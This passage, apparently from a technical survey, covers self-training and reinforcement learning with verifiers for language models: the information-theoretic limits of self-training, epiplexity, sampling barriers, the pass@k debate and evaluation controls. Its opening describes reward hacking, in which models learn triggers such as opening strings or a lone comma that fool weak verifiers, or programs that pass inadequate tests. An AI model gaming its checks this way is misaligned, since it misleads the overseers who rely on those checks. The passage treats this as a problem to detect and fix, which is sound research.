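5. Renew the verifier with errors from the current model, then measure its error rates again. To train Master-RM-7B, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting judge resisted strings that weren't in its training data and still agreed closely with human judgements. A larger version was less reliable and accepted a lone comma 5.1 percent of the time on another dataset. For test suites, it pays to look for the worst tasks first. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the larger suite. This predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, and just 18 of the 250 tasks accounted for about half of the cases.

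An imperfect repair to the verifier can reverse the trend. In the worked example, the errors that the verifier used to always accept start to become less common relative to correct answers once it accepts them less than 80 percent of the time. If a repair after round 5 blocked these errors completely, accuracy would reach 99.4 percent one round later.

An engineer can use a perfect verifier occasionally if it is too expensive to run at every step. Egashira and colleagues found that using one at one step in ten largely restored learning in runs that would otherwise have levelled off. Runs heading for collapse needed it at every second step. In most cases the models still learned the trigger, but combined it with correct answers. Similarly, Zhang cites an experiment in which training with an accurate reward cut the hacking rate to 3 percent, although the model could still hack. An engineer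 who later returns to a weaker verifier should therefore test for the old hack again.

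## Telling new ability from ability the model already had

A trusted check can show that accuracy rose, but not why. The model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may now solve every time problems it used to solve one time in ten. The second kind of gain is useful, but it ends once the model is reliable, and users could have gotten much of it by drawing more samples from the old model.

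### The argument that self-training adds no information

A theorem of information theory seems to rule out new ability altogether. The data-processing inequality covers a chain in which an unknown quantity *W* influences some data *X*, and someone then computes *Y* from *X* alone. It states that

$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W),$$

where *I*, the mutual information, measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Let *W* be a fact about the world, *X* the model, and *Y* everything that the model writes, along with any later version trained on that text. No amount of self-training can then give the model more information about *W* than it started with. Random sampling doesn't help, because the random numbers have nothing to do with *W*.

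Suppose a model must choose between two equally likely birth years for each of many poets. Its preferred year is right for 70 percent of them, and nothing else in the model separates the right cases from the wrong ones. Its preference then provides about 0.12 of the 1 bit needed to determine each birth year. Votes, confidence scores and the model's own verdicts all come from the model, so they can't raise the 70 percent. Checking a parish register would provide the missing 0.88 bits.

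Any external signal, such as the register, an answer key or a user who knows the poet, breaks the assumption that *Y* depends on *X* alone. The inequality therefore limits what a model can learn about the world only when it learns from internal signals.

It also doesn't account for how much computation is needed to use information. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that, by classical information theory, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because the rules already determine the best move in every position and so leave no uncertainty to remove. Yet the trained network plays better than any person, and what it learned takes megabytes to store.

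Factoring a number shows the same thing on a smaller scale. The number 829,348,951 has two prime factors, 7,919 and 104,729. Anyone who knows the number already has, in the technical sense, all the information about its factors. But someone who tries the primes in order finds the first factor only on the thousandth attempt. The inequality does not account for this effort because it is based on the assumption that people can instantly compute whatever follows from their data. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which is sceptical about self-improvement, accepts that more computation can improve access to information without raising the total.

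Self-training can in principle improve a model a great deal on tasks where the right answer follows from what the model and its verifier already contain, such as chess, arithmetic and formal proof. Facts such as birth years and laboratory results have to come from outside the model and verifier.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, which they call epiplexity. Consider every program *P* that can assign probabilities to the data *X* within a time limit *T*, and choose the one that minimises

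$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, which measures learnable structure, and the second is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random.

Computation can increase either quantity. A good pseudorandom generator might stretch a secret 100-bit seed into a million bits. In classical theory, the output contains 100 bits of information. An observer without the seed can't distinguish the output from coin tosses in any reasonable time, so its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits, but its epiplexity is almost zero because there is no pattern to learn.

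Finzi and colleagues looked for structure created by computation in cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule. They applied a rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the result. The models fully learned rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, almost at once. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output looked like noise. On rule 54, their error kept falling slowly as they picked up more patterns, and the epiplexity was high. The three programs are almost identical and take the same computing time, so the amount of computation alone doesn't determine how much there is to learn.

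This convincingly answers the claim that self-generated data can't teach a model anything, but it doesn't show that a particular loop will help. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is useful for a given task. It doesn't measure truth either, since a consistent but false multiplication table has plenty of structure.

The definition also has a version for a learner that already has a model, and this version agrees with the result for constant scores. If the time limit allows the learner to run the model, the best way to predict the model's unselected samples is to use the model itself. This requires only a few extra bits of program, so the samples contain almost nothing for the model to learn. Samples that pass a demanding filter can contain more. If only one program in a million passes a test suite, sampling until one passes would exceed the time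 limit. To predict which programs pass, the learner has to find patterns that separate them from the rest.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applied an epiplexity estimate to small self-play experiments, but presents them as diagnostic only. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, use a simpler measure. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's text and test how much harder the next round's text is to predict. They applied this to R-Zero, in which one model writes maths questions and another learns from majority votes on the answers. The measure reached zero in round 3, accuracy peaked in round 4, and a clear decline began in round 9. A value near zero may therefore be a useful reason to stop, but a high value is weaker evidence of progress, because gibberish would also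 be hard to predict.

### How much a filter adds

We can calculate how far a filter moves a model. If it keeps a share *a* of the samples, the probability of each kept text rises from *p*(*y*) to *q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*)/*a*. The KL divergence from the original distribution, in bits, is

$$\sum_y q(y)\log_2\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} = \log_2\frac{1}{a}.$$

A filter that keeps half the samples shifts the distribution by 1 bit, and one that keeps 1 in 64 shifts it by 6 bits. The shift is useful only to the extent that the filter accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones. The table shows four filters for a question that a model answers correctly 1 time in 64.

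| Filter | Share kept | Shift | Accuracy among kept samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 1 in 64 | 6 bits | 100% |
| Keeps samples with an irrelevant word | 1 in 64 | 6 bits | 1.6% |
| Keeps one particular wrong answer | 1 in 64 | 6 bits | 0% |
| Accepts 80% of right and 30% of wrong answers | 31% | 1.7 bits | 4.1% |

The formula assumes that acceptance depends only on the text, so it doesn't apply to a filter that keeps samples at random.

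Part of the shift that most real filters cause is unrelated to correctness. Suppose a model is right 30 percent of the time and the 80/30 verifier, which accepts 80 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, is a fixed program. It keeps 45 percent of the samples, a shift of 1.15 bits. The rise in accuracy from 30 to 53 percent accounts for only 0.17 bits. The other 0.98 bits come from changes in which right answers and which wrong answers the model gives.

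The size of the shift also doesn't show where the information came from. A confidence score can shift a model by 6 bits too, but by the data-processing inequality, none of those bits is new information about the world.

### Answers the model never samples

Each additional bit of selection doubles the number of samples needed for every one kept. Ten bits take about a thousand samples, and 20 bits about a million. Eventually the right answer is too rare to appear in a batch, so training can't directly reinforce it. Researchers sometimes call this the support barrier, after "support", the mathematical term for the set of outcomes with positive probability.

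A language model gives almost every text at least a tiny probability, so whether it can find a correct solution depends in practice on the number of samples. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight contains a success 0.8 percent of the time, and the model learns nothing from the other groups under GRPO. After ten passes through the training set, the chance of having sampled a success on that problem is still below 8 percent.

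Nvidia planned around this when it trained its Nemotron-3-Ultra model to write olympiad proofs, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). For reinforcement learning, the team kept only problems that the model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts. A problem with a 1 percent success rate had only a 4 percent chance of being kept. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) models a further danger of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Training may commit the model to a wrong approach before a rare right answer appears, which makes the right answer rarer still.

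A model can still get past the barrier by improving on easier problems. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and the model gets each step right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,250 attempts. If practice on short problems raises the success rate per step to 95 percent, it solves the whole problem 36 percent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls the exponential drop in success as steps are added a "multiplicative barrier" and argues that reinforcement learning overcomes it by improving skills the model already has. Tests on the long problem will show an ability that was practically absent before, even though the model could already do each step most of the time.

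A new ability may also be a new combination of familiar steps. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews experiments in which a model had separate skills but couldn't combine them until reinforcement learning taught it to, and the combinations it learned carried over to new settings. It also cites evidence that poor planning creates a "coverage wall" on unfamiliar maths problems. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) tracked 60 basic skills in models that operate a computer through text commands. Skills that were rare before reinforcement learning mostly stayed rare, but the set of skills the models used for a given task changed considerably.

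Training may still produce a complete solution that never appears in the original model's samples. But if a necessary step is also missing from the samples, the model probably needs outside help, such as a hint or a stronger teacher.

### The dispute over pass@k

Researchers have mostly used pass@k to try to tell new ability from better reliability. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the original, or "base", model should catch up with the trained one given enough attempts.

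In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen and Llama models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem.

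With so many attempts, a model could reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the result. They also found that training a model on a stronger model's solutions, called distillation, did extend the range of problems it could solve.

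*Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2025) had reached a similar conclusion about repeated self-training. With greedy decoding, later versions of Mistral-7B solved problems that the first fine-tuned version didn't. But when the first version was given 64 samples per problem, it solved nearly all of these too. This is good evidence for maths and programming, but it is meaningless for CommonsenseQA, where 64 blind guesses almost always include the right answer. The answers also became less varied in wording, meaning and equations with repeated training. Training on GSM8K with two of the three methods made the model worse at algebra problems from another benchmark. The third method raised its average score on them, but mainly on the easier problems.

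A fall in pass@k at large *k* does not rule out new ability, however. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 10 to 90 percent and lowers it on another from 1 to 0.1 percent. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5 to 45 percent, while average pass@256 falls from 96 to 61 percent. The curves cross because the model now solves the second problem less often, and a loss like this could hide new successes on other problems when the results are averaged.

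*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) makes this argument and supports it by tracking individual problems during training. The model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. When the updates used only problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is the best evidence among these studies that reinforcement learning can expand the set of problems a model can solve.

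Chance probably explains some of the gains and losses. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a second batch of samples from the untrained model would also "gain" some problems. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) counted both gains and losses and found that more questions lost a verified success than gained one. Small benchmarks are less informative. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" ability, partly because pass@64 for a Qwen3-14B model fell from 0.667 to 0.633, a difference of one problem in 30.

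The most careful accounting so far is by Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, who compared 20 released models with the models they started from. Yang splits each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing is the part that comes from reaching an answer before the token limit.
- Reliability is the part that comes from being right more often once finished.
- Reach is the trained model's score on problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the same quantity with the two models swapped. The subtraction removes most of the effect of chance.

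With short limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82 percent of the change. In the 16 cases where the starting model already finished nearly all its answers within the training limit, physics scores rose by an average of 3.2 points through reliability and 0.2 through finishing. Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and maths problems. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved and confirmed five as real differences. The starting model solved most of the others when given more attempts.

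These results also bear on the claim that longer training extends ability. ProRL v2, a model from a project on prolonged reinforcement learning, improved mostly by finishing more of its physics answers. Across the 20 models, the number of training steps had almost no correlation with reach (0.13). However, ProRL v2's reach rises to 6.7 points if problems on which the starting model ran out of tokens also count as unsolved. All the starting models had already learned long written reasoning, often from stronger teachers, so reinforcement learning may have had less left to add.

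In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested which tokens account for the gain from reinforcement learning, which raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 10.0 to 19.3 percent on 120 AIME problems. They let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. The result shows that most of the gain depends on a small number of decisions, and that the base model can carry out the rest. It doesn't show that the base model nearly had the ability, since a chess novice would also play much better if a master chose one move in 25.

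Current evidence suggests that reinforcement learning on a fixed set of questions mostly makes models more reliable. It also lets them solve a few new problems, but they lose the ability to solve some others. These findings describe common training recipes and don't establish a general limit. Most of the experiments also use models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

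### Learning from verdicts and learning from examples

In Yue and colleagues' study, distillation extended ability and reinforcement learning did not. This seems to conflict with *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025), which proves an advantage in the opposite direction. That paper compares "verifier-free" training, which imitates correct solutions from an expert, with "verifier-based" training, which learns from scores on the model's own attempts. Its verifier-free category includes imitation of the model's own correct samples, as in STaR. The filter that selects those samples is a verifier by Chojecki's definition, so the paper is really comparing two ways of using feedback.

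In their setting, a model may write up to *H* tokens and earns one point for every token left when it reaches the solution. With *n* training examples, the imitator can fall short of the best expert by an amount that grows like *H*/√*n*. A method that learns a verifier from *n* scored attempts falls short by at most about *H*/*n*. If *H* and *n* are both 10,000, these gaps are 100 points and 1 point, ignoring constants and logarithms. The imitator does worse because it copies long and short solutions alike, while the other method learns from the scores which solutions are better.

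The proof assumes that the base model's solutions vary greatly in length and that a reasonable share of them are clearly better than average. In an experiment with GPT-2 XL, an older language model, reinforcement learning did better than imitation under these conditions, and its advantage grew with *H*. When the base model's outputs were nearly uniform, imitation did better, mainly because the learned verifier had become less accurate.

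The theorem doesn't conflict with Yue and colleagues' result, because the experts differ. Setlur and colleagues require the expert to stay close to the base model, so it can't use solutions to which the base model gives zero probability. In distillation, the expert is a stronger teacher model, which can supply those solutions. For self-training, the theorem is a reason to use the verifier's rejections as well as its acceptances, but it doesn't remove the support barrier.

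### Training against rules and proof checkers

AlphaZero avoids the barrier largely because it plays against itself. Its opponent is always about as strong as it is, so its games keep producing both wins and losses to learn from. A set of maths problems doesn't adjust to the model's ability, and a model can fail every attempt at a problem that is too hard.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, applies the AlphaZero approach to mathematics. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained it to write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks that every step follows from the rules. According to Nature Asia (2025), they automatically translated 80 million mathematical statements into Lean, and the system learned to prove them by reinforcement learning. The program doesn't check whether the Lean statement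 matches the original problem, but this does little harm in training, because a proof of a mistranslated statement is still a valid proof.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains at test time, practising on the target problem and many variants of it (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026). Easier variants can provide the first successes, which the target problem alone might never produce. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal-level score (Google DeepMind, 2024). *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that reached gold-medal level a year later by combining informal reasoning with a search for Lean proofs.

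These systems are strong evidence that a reliable checker can support learning well beyond human examples, but weaker evidence about what training alone contributes, because they also search extensively when they solve a problem. People also supplied the original problems and the checker's rules. The Nemotron team instead had language models judge proofs in ordinary language. This covers mathematics that nobody has translated into Lean, but the judges' errors limit what the model can learn.

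### Controls for a reported gain

The following controls help determine where a gain came from. Each row assumes that the trained model still does clearly better than the comparison.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Repeat the training with random rewards | The gain came from the training procedure or from old habits, and would have appeared without an informative verifier |
| Repeat it with a reward only for format | The model just learned to present its answer where the grader looks for it |
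| Run the original model with its best temperature, truncation and prompt | A change of settings would have been enough |
| Give both models a much larger token limit | The model just learned to finish in time |
| Train models from several unrelated families | The gain depends on a peculiarity of one model, such as Qwen2.5-Math's habit of reasoning in code |
| Test on problems newer than all the training data | The model recalled answers it had already seen |
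| Compare pass@k at *k* in the hundreds | The model only became more reliable on problems it could already solve |

The controls overlap, so adding up the shares of the gain they explain can count some of it twice. Comparing the trained model with the strongest baseline is better. Even a simple baseline can recover a lot of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to begin every answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, accuracy rose from 10.0 to 13.2 percent, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the base model solved five of 30 problems with greedy decoding and an average of three with ordinary sampling, while the trained model solved about seven.

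The token limit matters most for models that reason at length. Yang selected problems on which the trained models had outperformed the starting models with a limit of 4,000 tokens, then tested both again with fresh samples. The trained models solved 68 percent of these problems and the starting models solved 44 percent. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved 80 percent. A fair comparison therefore uses at least the training limit, and preferably a larger one as well.

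Pass@k at large *k* needs the most care. It should use more than *k* samples, because a single batch of exactly *k* gives a noisy estimate. If *c* of *n* samples are correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For example, one success in 512 samples gives a pass@256 of 0.5. The problems should also be hard to guess, which excludes most multiple-choice tests, and someone should read some of the successful solutions.

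If the trained model wins at large *k*, it has either learned to solve new problems or made very rare successes more common. To separate these, an evaluator can take the problems that the original model failed in every attempt and draw a second, equally large batch from both models. The original model's successes in this batch show how many of the apparent gains were due to chance. Even then, a problem with 256 failures could have a success rate of up to about 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, about one in eleven groups of eight samples would contain a success for training to reinforce.
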